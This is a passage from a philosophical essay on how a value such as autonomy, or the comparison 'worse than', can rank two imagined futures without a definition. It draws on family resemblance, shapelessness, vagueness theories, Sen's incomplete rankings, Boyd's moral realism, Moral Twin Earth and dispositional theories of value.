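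Moore lists things that almost everyone finds beautiful and relies on readers to recognise beauty from these examples, without giving a test for beauty or goodness. Most readers can easily tell the beautiful world from the ugly one. They may not agree that it is better, and Moore only hopes that some will. He admits that the case is extreme and that nobody will ever face such a choice.

Moore later changed his mind. In his 1912 book, where he compared a world of pure pleasure with a richer one, he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. The unseen sunsets seem to fail that condition. Moore had no definition in either 1903 or 1912, so his change of mind shows that someone can revise a verdict of this kind without one. It also shows how little support he had for his verdicts, since a reader who still preferred the older one could defend it only by saying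 that it seemed right.

The speaker can't just apply Moore's argument to autonomy, because autonomy doesn't seem simple in the way that yellow does. But she can use the argument if her critic asks her to define "worse" instead. He would have trouble defining "worse" himself, though he uses the word whenever he says that less satisfaction is worse than more.

### Likenesses that overlap

A word can also lack a definition because the things it covers are too varied. Wittgenstein, who used games to show that the things we call by one name needn't share a feature, compared them to members of a family. One has the father's build and another has his eyes, while a third walks like an aunt. The structure is easy to see with letters. Suppose four activities have these features:

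| Activity | Features |
|---|---|
| W | a, b, c |
| X | b, c, d |
| Y | c, d, e |
| Z | d, e, f |

Each activity shares two features with the next, but W and Z share none, so no feature belongs to all four. Someone who refused to use the word until they found a common feature would never use it.

Autonomy may be a value we can recognise without a definition. A freed slave has escaped another person's orders, and a recovered addict has escaped a craving of his own. But a student who thinks hard about her parents' religion and decides to keep it hasn't escaped anything. We might count all three as gains in autonomy and still find it hard to say what they share that other improvements in life lack.

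Even so, failing to find a common feature doesn't prove there isn't one. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that to play a game is to try voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles, a definition that fits a surprising number of Wittgenstein's cases. If Suits was right, people had recognised games for thousands of years before anyone could define one.

A more serious difficulty is that likenesses are easy to find. Chess is like a battle, and a chessboard is like a bathroom floor. People who have learned the word "game" know which likenesses count, but the idea of family resemblance doesn't explain how they know this or settle whether someone who counted different likenesses would be wrong.

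### Whether cruelty has a pattern

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that cruel acts might have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using value words. Perhaps we can see why they belong together only if we already understand "cruel". Philosophers call this the shapelessness of value words. McDowell still accepted that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some way that we can describe without value words. If one slap is cruel and another isn't, there must be a further difference, perhaps in who was slapped or why.

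Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes some of the examples that make the idea attractive. In Margaret Little's examples, a person might be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing somebody sensitive or forgetting to send a party invitation, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. Simon Kirchin points out that it may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it. Refusing may be kind if her teeth are at risk, but if someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate despite that risk.

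A test for cruelty is hard to write. "Causing bodily pain" counts the spinal tap as cruel but not the party. "Causing distress without caring about it" is better, but it also covers a chess champion who is indifferent to his opponents' disappointment. "Causing distress without caring enough about it" works rather well, but a person has to know a good deal about cruelty to judge how much care is enough.

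If McDowell is right, the critic is demanding an impossible test for autonomy, one that anyone could apply without sharing the speaker's concerns. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) argues that philosophers who take words like "cruel" to be irreducible in this way are committed to much else, including the radical view that morality doesn't rest on general principles.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that shapelessness would make such words impossible to learn. A child hears adults call perhaps a few dozen acts cruel, then applies the word to acts that no adult has mentioned. If she had detected nothing in common among the first acts, she could only guess about new ones. She does much better than guessing, so she must have picked up a pattern. Their paper *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* also describes how closely moral verdicts follow descriptive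 facts. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think he did wrong. If we learn that he had to break it to save a life, we decide that he did right. If we then learn that many more people died because he broke it, we return to our original verdict.

McDowell's defenders can answer that the child did learn to recognise cruelty. She learned by coming to care about what the adults cared about, and someone who didn't care would be unable to go on after the first few dozen cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that a word applies to a thing because of how the thing is, so something about the descriptive facts must make "cruel" apply. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, doesn't find this compelling, and the argument does seem to leave a gap, since each cruel act may be cruel because of some descriptive fact about it even if those facts differ without limit from act to act.

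The argument from learning is harder to answer. A child has a finite brain and still learns to sort new acts in roughly the way other people do, which suggests that the sorting follows a pattern. But this pattern may be no use to the critic. English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", though few of them could state the rule they are following. The pattern in our use of "cruel" might be far longer and messier than a rule about adjectives, and a person who had learned it perfectly could still be unable to state a test for cruelty.

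Väyrynen doubts that the dispute reveals anything peculiar to values. It may be just as hard to say what all painful things have in common without using "painful" or a similar word, yet in his view "painful" isn't a value word. He thinks some terms in biology behave the same way. So a critic who rejects "autonomy" because he can't say in other terms what its cases have in common may have to reject "painful" too. Väyrynen also notes that nobody has offered a direct argument for shapelessness, and that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it.

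### Defining by example

When a word has clear cases but no known formula, people can define it by pointing to those cases. Muehlhauser does this for consciousness, borrowing a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The positive examples include sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams. The negative examples include the release of growth hormone and reactions to images that flash by too quickly to notice. Consciousness is then the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

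Muehlhauser adds a pair of examples from his teenage years. He would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and not notice until the play ended, perhaps five seconds later, when the pain flooded in. The pain he then felt is a positive example, and whatever his nervous system was doing about the injury during those five seconds is, as far as he knows, a negative one. The pair is useful because the ankle and the injury are the same in both examples, which makes it easier to see what he means.

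He had more trouble with the negative examples. Most people would offer a rock, but panpsychists think that rocks may be conscious too. Some part of his brain may even have felt the ankle before he did. So he changed the definition to cover what the uncontested positive examples have and the least contested negative ones plausibly lack. If scientists later discovered that something in him had been in pain all along, he would move those five seconds to the list of positive examples, without having to say that he had been talking about something else.

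The speaker could define autonomy in the same way. She could put a householder who chose her own work and home on one list and the prisoner in solitary confinement on the other. But these two also differ in comfort and company, so the critic might suspect that "autonomy" is just the speaker's word for a pleasant life. She needs pairs like the one with the ankle. She could compare a plumber who runs his own struggling business with a man of the same temperament whose kindly relatives make all his decisions and keep him in comfort. If people agree that the plumber has more autonomy, though he has less of nearly everything else, she has pointed at something other than comfort, even if they don't agree that he has the better life.

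### Agreement and correction

Examples can lead to a wrong definition if too many of them are bad. Wolfsdorf makes this point against Prior's comparison with classification. A scientist can work from a sample that includes some impostors, but most of it has to be genuine. Suppose two people list ten acts they think are brave, and eight really are. What the eight have in common will be clear, and the other two will look like exceptions. If only three are brave and the rest are reckless, the brave acts will look like exceptions and the same method will produce a definition of recklessness.

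Two people who sort the same unfamiliar cases in the same way are unlikely to be guessing, but they may have learned the same mistake. Wolfsdorf's example is that most Greeks would have counted harming one's enemies as just, whereas in the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. If Socrates was right, what the Greeks took to be one of the clearest cases of justice was unjust. He relied on other beliefs about justice to reach this conclusion, and Wolfsdorf complains that the dialogues give no compelling reason to think those beliefs were true.

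So people who rely on cases need a way to find out when they have misjudged one. More facts will sometimes reveal the mistake, as they did with the broken promise. Suppose the speaker says that a man whose parents picked his wife lacks autonomy, but then hears that he asked them to, turned down two of their candidates and could have turned down the third. If she withdraws her verdict, her critic has learned part of what it depended on.

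People can also find out that something irrelevant has been influencing their judgments. Muehlhauser watched a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked nonchalant, and he first thought that it couldn't be conscious, or it would have been writhing in agony. Then he realized that a crab in agony might look like that. He suspects that we are also quicker to grant moral standing to anything with a roughly human face, though few of us would defend that as a reason.

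None of these corrections requires a definition, but each requires the person judging to treat some fact as a reason to change her mind. If the speaker can't imagine learning anything about B that would lead her to say its people had autonomy after all, her critic has good reason to doubt that she is recognising anything. Her position is stronger if she can say what she would look for, such as whether people in B may refuse the decisions that others make for them, and what happens to those who do. Those questions are enough for the two of them to start investigating B, though they aren't a general test for autonomy and may not help with a future very unlike anything she has judged before.

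## How a vague value can still rank two futures

Suppose the speaker and her critic have investigated future B and agree about who makes which decisions there. They may still not know whether to call some of its people autonomous. A woman could be a borderline case if her advisers choose her work but she can veto their choice. The critic might then argue that such a vague word can't support a claim as definite as "B is worse than A".

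A vague word can still support a sharp comparison. "Tall" is vague, but we can measure which of two men is taller. In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu (2016) explains that "taller than" is sharp because it compares places on a single scale. "Balder than" is vague because baldness depends on the number of hairs, their thickness and where they grow, and nothing tells us exactly how to combine these. He imagines photographs from the late 1920s in which Gandhi has short, thin hair spread evenly over his head, while Churchill has longer, thicker hair that leaves bare patches. Both men are clearly bald, but there seems to be no answer to which is balder. Still, this Gandhi is clearly balder than a young Churchill with a full head of hair.

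"More autonomous than" and "better than" are probably vague, like "balder than", so the speaker needs a way to tell which comparisons are clear.

### Three theories of vagueness

Philosophers developed their theories of vagueness largely in response to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. A one-day-old person is a child. If someone is a child today, one more day surely can't end her childhood. But applying that principle 36,500 times leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old woman is a child. Rejecting the principle avoids this conclusion, but then there seems to be a last day of childhood. The same puzzle arises for futures. If A is better than B, a tiny rise in B's satisfaction surely can't change that, yet enough tiny rises might. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists three of the most popular responses.

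Epistemicists think childhood has a last day, but that we can't know which day it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Timothy Williamson thinks that how people use a word fixes its boundary, but that the result is as unpredictable as the weather in the distant future. Someone could name the right day only by luck. On this view, there is also an exact rate at which extra autonomy makes up for lost satisfaction, although nobody knows it. The speaker can still know that A is better than B if A would be better at every rate she can't rule out.

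Many philosophers can't believe that such vague words have exact boundaries. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can even fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. An epistemicist can answer that if someone bets, for each day in turn, that it isn't the last day of a woman's childhood, he must lose one of the bets, because if he won them all she would never grow up.

Supervaluationists think that vague words have no hidden boundary. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, calls vagueness a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Every number above 15 is "nice", and every number below 13 is not. The rules don't cover 14, so it would be pointless to investigate whether 14 is nice. But we could add a rule that does cover it, and as long as we left the settled numbers alone, we would be completing the word rather than changing it. Each way of completing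 the word is an admissible sharpening. In *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007), for example, "old" could mean 60 and over or 65 and over, but not 10 and over.

A vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and false if it is false on every one. If Jim is 64, "Jim is old" is neither true nor false. Fine compares a vague word to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion". These notes include connections between words. Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red. Neither "it is pink" nor "it is red" is true, but "it is pink and red" is false, because any sharpening that makes the blob pink also stops it being red. Similarly, no admissible sharpening of "better" can make both A better than B and B better than A.

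Supervaluationism has the odd consequence that "There is a last day of childhood" is true, because every sharpening of "childhood" supplies one, even though it is not true of any particular day that it is the last. Critics complain that supervaluationists assert that such a day exists and then retract the claim when asked about it. Fine answers that the day differs from one sharpening to the next.

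Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees, usually from 0 to 1. As a girl grows up, "she is a child" becomes slightly less true every day. "A is better than B" might likewise be true to degree 0.9. Nicholas Smith argues that any adequate account of vagueness needs such degrees. But the usual rule for joining two sentences with "and" makes the whole as true as its less true part. If "it is pink" and "it is red" are each half true, "it is pink and red" is also half true, when it should be false. Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", and degree theorists seem to do just that by replacing one sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences above and below 0.32.

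In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome shows how sharpenings can offer some of the advantages of degrees. Suppose two colours are both borderline cases of being redder than a certain orange. If one counts as redder than the orange on every sharpening on which the other does, and on some further sharpenings too, it has the stronger claim to be redder than the orange. We can rank the claims this way without assigning a number to either.

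If A is better than B wherever anyone could reasonably draw the line, an epistemicist can say we know that A is better, a supervaluationist can say it is true that A is better, and a degree theorist can say it is completely true. The three theories differ most over borderline cases.

### Ranking by unanimity

Let S be the set of admissible sharpenings of a value, and let V(X) be how much of that value a future X has on a given sharpening. The unanimity rule is then:

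A is determinately better than B if and only if V(A) > V(B) on every sharpening in S.

The speaker can first apply the rule to autonomy alone. On one sharpening, autonomy might be the share of important decisions people make for themselves. On another, it might also depend on how easily they can refuse what others decide for them. If people in A do better on every sharpening, A determinately has more autonomy, even if nobody can choose between the sharpenings.

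To show that B is worse overall, she also has to weigh autonomy against satisfaction. Let us add a future C, where people report more satisfaction than in A or B and have an amount of autonomy between the two. Suppose for now that we can score each future out of ten on both counts, and that its value is a weighted average:

V = w × satisfaction + (1 − w) × autonomy.

The weight w is the share of importance given to satisfaction. Suppose "better" is vague, so that w may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

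| Future | Satisfaction | Autonomy | V | V if w = 0.3 | V if w = 0.5 | V if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 6 + w | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 4 + 5w | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

A's lead over B is 4 − 5w, which falls from 2.5 to 0.5 as w rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Because the lead is positive throughout that range, A is determinately better than B, even though B has more satisfaction and nobody has said what w is.

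A's lead over C is 2 − 4w, which is positive when w is below 0.5 and negative when w is above 0.5, so neither future is determinately better. An epistemicist would say that one of them is almost certainly better but that we can't know which. A supervaluationist would say that "A is better than C" is neither true nor false, and a degree theorist might call it half true.

A and C are incommensurate, not equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to A would make it better than C. Raising A's autonomy from 6 to 6.2 makes it better than the old A at every admissible weight, but its lead over C is then 2.2 − 4.2w, which still changes sign within the range, at about w = 0.52. Philosophers such as Broome and Ruth Chang disagree about how someone should choose between futures like these.

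C, finally, beats B by 2 − w. That is positive for any weight at all, because C scores higher on both counts.

### Why the limits matter

If w can instead be anything from 0 to 1, the speaker can no longer say that A is better than B, because the two tie at w = 0.8 and B is ahead above that. The only lead that holds across the whole range is C's over B.

Nobody could say what w was in either version of the example, so the critic can't refute the speaker just by pointing out that she doesn't know it. He has to show that weights above 0.8 are admissible, and she has to give a reason for excluding them.

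Clear cases can rule out some values of w. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied with his lot. Sen can't believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. Anyone who agrees has ruled out w = 1, though perhaps not w = 0.9.

Comparing more closely matched futures gives tighter limits on w. In future P = (9, 1), people are delighted with their lives but decide almost nothing for themselves. In future Q = (6, 8), they are moderately satisfied and decide most things. Q's lead over P is 7 − 10w, so if Q is clearly better, w must be below 0.7. In a third future, (1, 9), people run their own lives and are miserable. A future of (8, 6) leads this one by 10w − 3, so if it is clearly better, w must be above 0.3. Together, these two judgements give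 the example's range of 0.3 to 0.7, although neither is a judgement about weights.

The critic may not share them. But if he thinks B is better than A, his weight for satisfaction must be above 0.8, so he must also prefer P to Q. If he accepts that, he and the speaker disagree about how much autonomy matters, and defining autonomy wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If he finds P repellent, he has a reason to reconsider his view of B.

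### Sen's incomplete rankings

Sen has long defended incomplete rankings. The simplest is what he calls the dominance partial ordering. If one way of life has more of some valuable thing than another, and no less of any other valuable thing, it offers a higher standard of living. This rule places C above B but doesn't rank A against either of them. To rank more pairs, Sen says, we have to judge how important the different things are.

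We needn't judge this exactly. Piggins and Salles describe how Sen allows a range of weights and ranks two states of a person's life only where the weights in the range agree. He treats inequality in a similar way, by using several measures at once. Suppose the poorest, middle and richest thirds of three countries receive these shares of national income:

| Country | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
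|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Y | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Z | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Country X is more unequal than country Y if we measure inequality by how little the poorest third gets, but Y is more unequal than X if we measure it by how much the richest third gets. Country Z is more unequal than X and Y on both measures. Someone who ranks countries only where the measures agree will rank Z as the most unequal but won't rank X against Y.

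Piggins and Salles point out that this is close to supervaluationism, with each measure as a sharpening of "more unequal than". But where the measures disagree, a supervaluationist says that "X is more unequal than Y" is neither true nor false, whereas in Sen's ordering it is false, and so is "Y is more unequal than X".

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gave two reasons not to pick one measure just to get a complete ranking. The first is that a precise statement of an ambiguous idea should capture the ambiguity. Most people's idea of inequality doesn't settle whether X or Y is more unequal, so a formula that ranks them adds something to the idea, and anyone who relies on the formula may mistake the addition for a discovery. The second reason is practical. Even if a complete ranking exists, we can act on the parts we have worked out without waiting for the rest.

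In his 1985 lectures Sen said of the standard of living that "we cannot just redefine it in some convenient but arbitrary way". He also wanted a concept that people could use, and admitted that the two aims conflict. He gave the example of William Petty, who pioneered the measurement of national income in the 1670s. Petty thought that the condition of the people included their safety and "each Man's particular Happiness", but he insisted on expressing himself in number, weight or measure, and he estimated almost nothing but their wealth. The critic may similarly leave out part of what matters if he judges B by its average satisfaction because that is the number he can get.

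### Who decides what is admissible

A critic could object that the speaker has only replaced one problem with another, since she couldn't say what autonomy was and now can't say what makes a sharpening admissible. Fine officially treats admissibility as a primitive notion, one he uses without defining. If she may decide for herself which sharpenings are admissible, she can rank A above B by excluding every weight that favours B.

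No individual decides what counts as "old", and other speakers would correct anyone who applied the word to a child of ten. The same goes for "autonomy". If a sharpening, or more precise definition, of the word gives a prisoner in solitary confinement more autonomy than a householder, it gets a clear case wrong, and the speaker can reject it without asking anyone to share her moral views.

It is harder to decide which sharpenings of "better" are admissible. A hedonist philosopher, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, might set w at 1. He may be mistaken, but he isn't misusing the word. If every sharpening that a competent speaker of English could adopt is admissible, his weight has to be included, and it can rule out the verdict that A is better than B. The speaker can exclude his weight only with a moral argument, such as Sen's about the contented poor man. The range from 0.3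 to 0.7 is therefore partly a moral claim, and she shouldn't present it as a fact about language. Her narrower claim, that B has less autonomy, doesn't depend on that moral claim, and a hedonist can accept it.

It may also be unclear whether something counts towards a value at all. Constantinescu imagines two people who are equally kind, just and honest, though one is chaster, and supposes that it is indeterminate whether chastity is a virtue. The chaster person is more virtuous on sharpenings that count chastity and equally virtuous on the others, so she is not determinately more virtuous, however chaste she is. Autonomy may have parts like this. If it is unclear whether freedom from one's own cravings is part of autonomy, a future that differs from ours only in that addiction has been cured wouldn't have determinately more autonomy, though it wouldn't have less on any sharpening.

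### Limits that are themselves vague

The limits of a vague word are usually vague too. It would be strange if a weight of 0.7 were admissible and a weight of 0.701 were not. Similarly, twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The limits of those limits may also be vague, and so on without end. Fine sees no natural place for the series to stop, although he thinks we have no clear intuitions beyond the second or third step. Others, including Crispin Wright, deny that there is any such series.

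The speaker can compare A with B without settling the exact upper limit for w. Suppose the limit is vague but clearly lies between 0.6 and 0.75. B overtakes A only at 0.8, so A is ahead wherever the limit falls. If the limit might be as high as 0.85, it is unclear whether A is determinately better, and she should say so. C's lead over B doesn't depend on the limit. Vague limits mainly affect close verdicts, which a careful speaker would treat with caution anyway.

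### Whether the scores assume a measure

The example gave A an autonomy score of 6 and B a score of 2, although the speaker had admitted that she couldn't measure autonomy. Her critic may suspect that both the scores and the weights depend on a measure she doesn't have. If someone doubled every autonomy score and kept the same values of w, autonomy would count for twice as much. A range for w such as 0.3 to 0.7 therefore has no meaning until we know how much autonomy one point stands for.

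She can do without exact scores. Keep the satisfaction scores at 7 and 8, and let the autonomy scores be a for A and b for B. A is better when

a − b > w / (1 − w).

The right-hand side is largest at the top of the range, where w = 0.7 and it is about 2.33. She only needs the gap in autonomy to be larger than that. If A's autonomy score could be anything from 5 to 7, and B's anything from 1 to 2.5, the gap would be at least 2.5, so A would still rank higher on every sharpening.

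But she still needs some idea of the size of the gap. If she can say only that A has more autonomy than B, the difference might be tiny, and B's extra satisfaction might outweigh it. She could then rank only C above B, because that ranking requires only "more" and "less". The critic is right that anyone who says B is worse overall, despite its greater satisfaction, needs at least a rough idea of how much autonomy its people have lost. People often have such an idea. We can judge without a scale that someone who goes to prison loses far more autonomy than someone whose employer picks her pension plan.

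Exact scores would not have made all the comparisons sharp either. In another of Constantinescu's examples, Cee scores 97 on a test of numerical ability and 52 on a test of verbal ability, while Dee scores 75 on both. He supposes that nothing else matters to intelligence. If the two scores count equally, Dee wins by 150 to 149. If numerical ability counts for just over 51% of the total, Cee wins. It therefore seems indeterminate which of them is more intelligent.

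Constantinescu then supposes that we adopt a strict criterion under which people are intelligent if and only if they score at least 51 on both tests. Cee and Dee both pass, but we still can't say which of them is more intelligent. Similarly, the critic could get the test for autonomy he asked for, learn that everyone in both futures is autonomous, and be no closer to knowing which future has more autonomy.

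### When no sharpening is ruled out

The speaker used clear cases to rule out sharpenings. If she replaces autonomy with "authentic vitality", and that phrase turns out to be empty, we have no grounds for rejecting any set of scores. On one sharpening, C has a vitality score of 10 and B has 0, and on another the scores are reversed. If satisfaction and vitality count equally, C is worth 9.5 and B 4 on the first sharpening, but C is worth 4.5 and B 9 on the second.

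With autonomy, C beat B at every weight. With authentic vitality, C is sure to beat B only if satisfaction receives nearly all the weight. Some pairs of futures may differ so much in satisfaction that one wins whatever their vitality scores are, but then the ranking comes entirely from satisfaction. An empty term excludes no sharpening, so it can't by itself rank any future above another.

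## Referring to a value that nobody can yet define

So far the speaker has relied on clear cases of autonomy, which anyone who understands the word would accept. But people can also talk about a thing for centuries, and be badly mistaken about it, before they find out what it is. Aristotle thought water was an element, and he could be wrong about water only because his word for it already referred to it. If "autonomy" works the same way, the people in B might lack autonomy even though nobody can yet say what it is.

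### Water before chemistry

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how this could happen. On their theory, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* summarizes, people once gave the name "water" to samples of a liquid, and the name then applied to anything with the same internal structure as those samples. Later speakers learned the word from earlier ones. The structure turned out to be H2O, so people had been talking about H2O before anyone knew it.

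Putnam illustrated the idea with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical structure, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet Putnam thought that a traveller from Earth who pointed at a Twin Earth river that year and said "That's water" would have been wrong, and many philosophers agree. On Twin Earth the word "water" refers to XYZ, so the two peoples were talking about different things.

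This is a reply to the semantic objection, which depends on the assumption that a word means nothing unless somebody has a criterion for it. Nobody in 1750 had a criterion for telling H2O from XYZ, but "water" still referred only to H2O.

Other words turned out not to refer to a single kind of thing. "Jade" covers two different minerals. "Phlogiston", the eighteenth-century chemists' word for a substance they thought burning things gave off, refers to nothing, although they used it as confidently as "water". The speaker can't tell which of these words "autonomy" resembles just by thinking about how she uses it.

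### Boyd on "good"

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd extended this kind of theory to "good". A moral realist thinks that moral statements are true or false, and that their truth is largely independent of anyone's opinion.

Boyd thinks a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes might include people recognising easy cases, teaching one another roughly correct beliefs, or deferring to experts. On his account, nobody needs to have pointed at samples of goodness and named them. Boyd says that the property regulates the use of the word, though the regulation can be quite loose. He thinks Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

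To explain what sort of property goodness is, Boyd compares it to health, among other things. He doesn't expect a formula like H2O. Healthy people tend to sleep well, eat well, have energy and recover quickly from a cold. These features go together because each helps to sustain the others, or because some process in the body sustains them all. A person can lack one or two and still be healthy. Boyd calls such a group of features a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes by which a body keeps itself stable.

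Medical research can settle some hard questions about who is healthier than whom, sometimes with surprising answers, but it leaves others open. Boyd thinks we would gain nothing by forcing an answer to those. He makes the same point about species. When one species is slowly splitting into two, some populations lie in between, and a biologist who drew a sharp line through them would hide a fact about evolution.

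Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster too, made up of things that satisfy important human needs. Besides physical and medical needs, he lists love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever unites them. Boyd compares balancing these goods to designing a car, where an engineer has to balance economy, comfort and performance, but a technical advance may allow more of all three.

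Finally, Boyd has to show that this cluster regulates what people call good. He thinks human evolution makes it unsurprising that we can recognise many of our own and other people's needs. When we translate a foreign language, we identify its moral words by looking for discussions of human goods and harms. Experience also corrects us. Boyd thinks people could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only after they had learned from the first limited democracies.

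One objection is that powerful people often decide what everyone else calls right. In sixteenth-century Europe, for example, talk of the divine right of kings served kings and aristocrats. Boyd agrees, but he replies that the doctrine would have been useless to kings if talk of rights hadn't usually been connected to other people's real needs. Similarly, fake banknotes are worth printing only where most banknotes are genuine.

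The theory also offers an answer to Moore's open question argument. Christopher Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains that Boyd and his allies accept that no definition of "good" in natural terms is true just because of what the word means, but think such a definition could still be discovered to be true. A person can understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water is H2O, so the fact that people can wonder whether pleasure is good doesn't show that goodness isn't a natural property.

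Boyd's list includes control over one's own life, so his account gives the speaker much of what she wants. If he is right, she can say that B is worse without defining autonomy or goodness, and whether her claim is true doesn't depend on what the people in B think of it.

But the loss of one good doesn't automatically make B worse overall. In most real societies, people who lose control over their lives also lose other goods, such as the respect of whoever controls them. Boyd thinks this is why rival moral theories agree about almost all actual cases: when goods rise and fall together, it matters little which one a theory emphasises. In B, however, people have less control and more satisfaction. Boyd expects some questions about such cases to have no answer, particularly when philosophers have contrived the cases. To find out whether the question about B has one, investigators would have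 to learn what happens to friendship, cooperation and other goods when people go for decades without making their own decisions. Boyd acknowledges relying on optimistic assumptions here, and he claims only to have made moral realism plausible.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth to argue against Boyd. The people of their Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate actions and institutions and to reason about well-being, and they are normally inclined to do what they call right. But in the story, a property having to do with the consequences of actions regulates our use of these words, while a different property, having to do with duties, regulates theirs. The difference arises because our twins feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

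If the two peoples met, a woman from Earth might say it would be right to break a certain promise in order to help several strangers, and a man from Moral Twin Earth might say it would not. On Boyd's theory, "right" refers to one property when she says it and another when he does, so their statements could both be true. They would not contradict each other, just as one person's "I'm hungry" does not contradict another person's "I'm not".

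Yet the woman and the man do seem to disagree. They could learn exactly which property regulates each of their words and still argue about the promise. Chemists from the two planets, by contrast, would have nothing left to argue about once they learned that one planet has H2O and the other XYZ, because they would see that they had been using one word for two liquids. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, conclude that realists who treat moral words like the names of natural kinds become relativists.

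The speaker has reason to worry about this. Suppose that a cluster in which control matters a great deal regulates her use of "better", and a cluster in which contentment matters far more regulates her critic's. Then "A is better" is true when she says it and "B is better" is true when he says it. They have only misunderstood each other's vocabulary, though anyone who overheard them would think they really disagreed.

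Boyd could reply that both of them are human and have much the same needs, so a single cluster probably regulates both their words. He attributes most moral disagreement to differences in history and the distorting influence of class interests. The reply is plausible for two people in the same town, but less so if one of them has grown up in B, where people might come to need different things.

If the speaker herself moved to B and slowly came to use "good" as its people do, her new opinion that B is better might not contradict her old one, though she would surely think she had changed her mind. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* develops an objection along these lines.

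### Two realist answers

In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord answers that realists have been looking for the wrong sort of property. We defer to chemists about what water is because we expect the word to pick out something that matters for scientific explanation. We don't defer to any scientist about what is good; we change our minds about that when we change our moral theory, and scientific findings count only where that theory makes them relevant. Sayre-McCord therefore suggests that "good" refers to a kind of thing that matters morally, whether or not it helps explain anything. The two peoples could then be talking about the same thing, despite their different psychologies, and at least one of them would be wrong about it.

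Sayre-McCord gives the speaker and her critic a reason to think that they are disagreeing about the same thing. But they were already arguing about which kinds of thing matter morally, and he doesn't give them a way to settle that question.

Timothy Williamson, who thinks that vague words have hidden boundaries, gives a blunter answer in *Good as Usual* (2025). He is responding to Sharon Street, who argued in 2006 that if another community's "good" could have picked out a different property, then nothing independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose "good" is better. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson asks why this should stop both communities from stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. The comments agree with him, because all that depends on us is which property our word picks out, and that is true of every word. The British and the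 Americans call different birds "robins", but neither bird's diet depends on what people call it.

Williamson's answer keeps the truths independent of us by giving up the claim that the two sides disagree. That does no harm with robins, because birdwatchers can use the Latin names instead. But the speaker and her critic may have to vote on whether to build A or B, and they would still have to decide how to vote even if they found that they meant different things by "better".

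People seldom wait for philosophers to define ethical words before using them. In *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to have, Askell and Carlsmith use "goodness" and "wisdom" without defining them first. They generally mean an ethical term "to signify whatever it normally does when used in that context".

### What people would want on reflection

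The speaker could instead explain "worse" by what people would prefer if they were thinking well. The best-known theory of this kind is in David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Lewis says that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions.

Lewis then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He thinks that to value something is to want to want it. An addict who wants his drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as anyone could. "We" refers to the speaker and people relevantly like her.

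Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021) reports that Lewis described his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". On this view, value depends on our attitudes, but we can still be wrong about what is valuable. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) illustrates this kind of mistake with Denny, who can buy a grand piano or give the money to a charity that would use it to save several lives. He is inclined to buy the piano, but he would want to give the money away if he vividly imagined what saving those lives means.

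Michael Smith (1989) proposed a similar theory of rightness, and saw it as compatible with Lewis's theory of value. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires coherent. Smith asks what she would want her actual, imperfect self to do. If a man in B has never made a decision, his fully rational self might love to run a business but advise him to start by choosing his own lunch.

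On this account, "B is worse than A" means that people who fully understood both futures and had reflected carefully would prefer A. The critic can't refute that with satisfaction surveys from B, because the people who answered them may never have imagined living any other way. The claim could be true even if everyone in B had stopped caring about autonomy, provided that "we" refers to people like the speaker.

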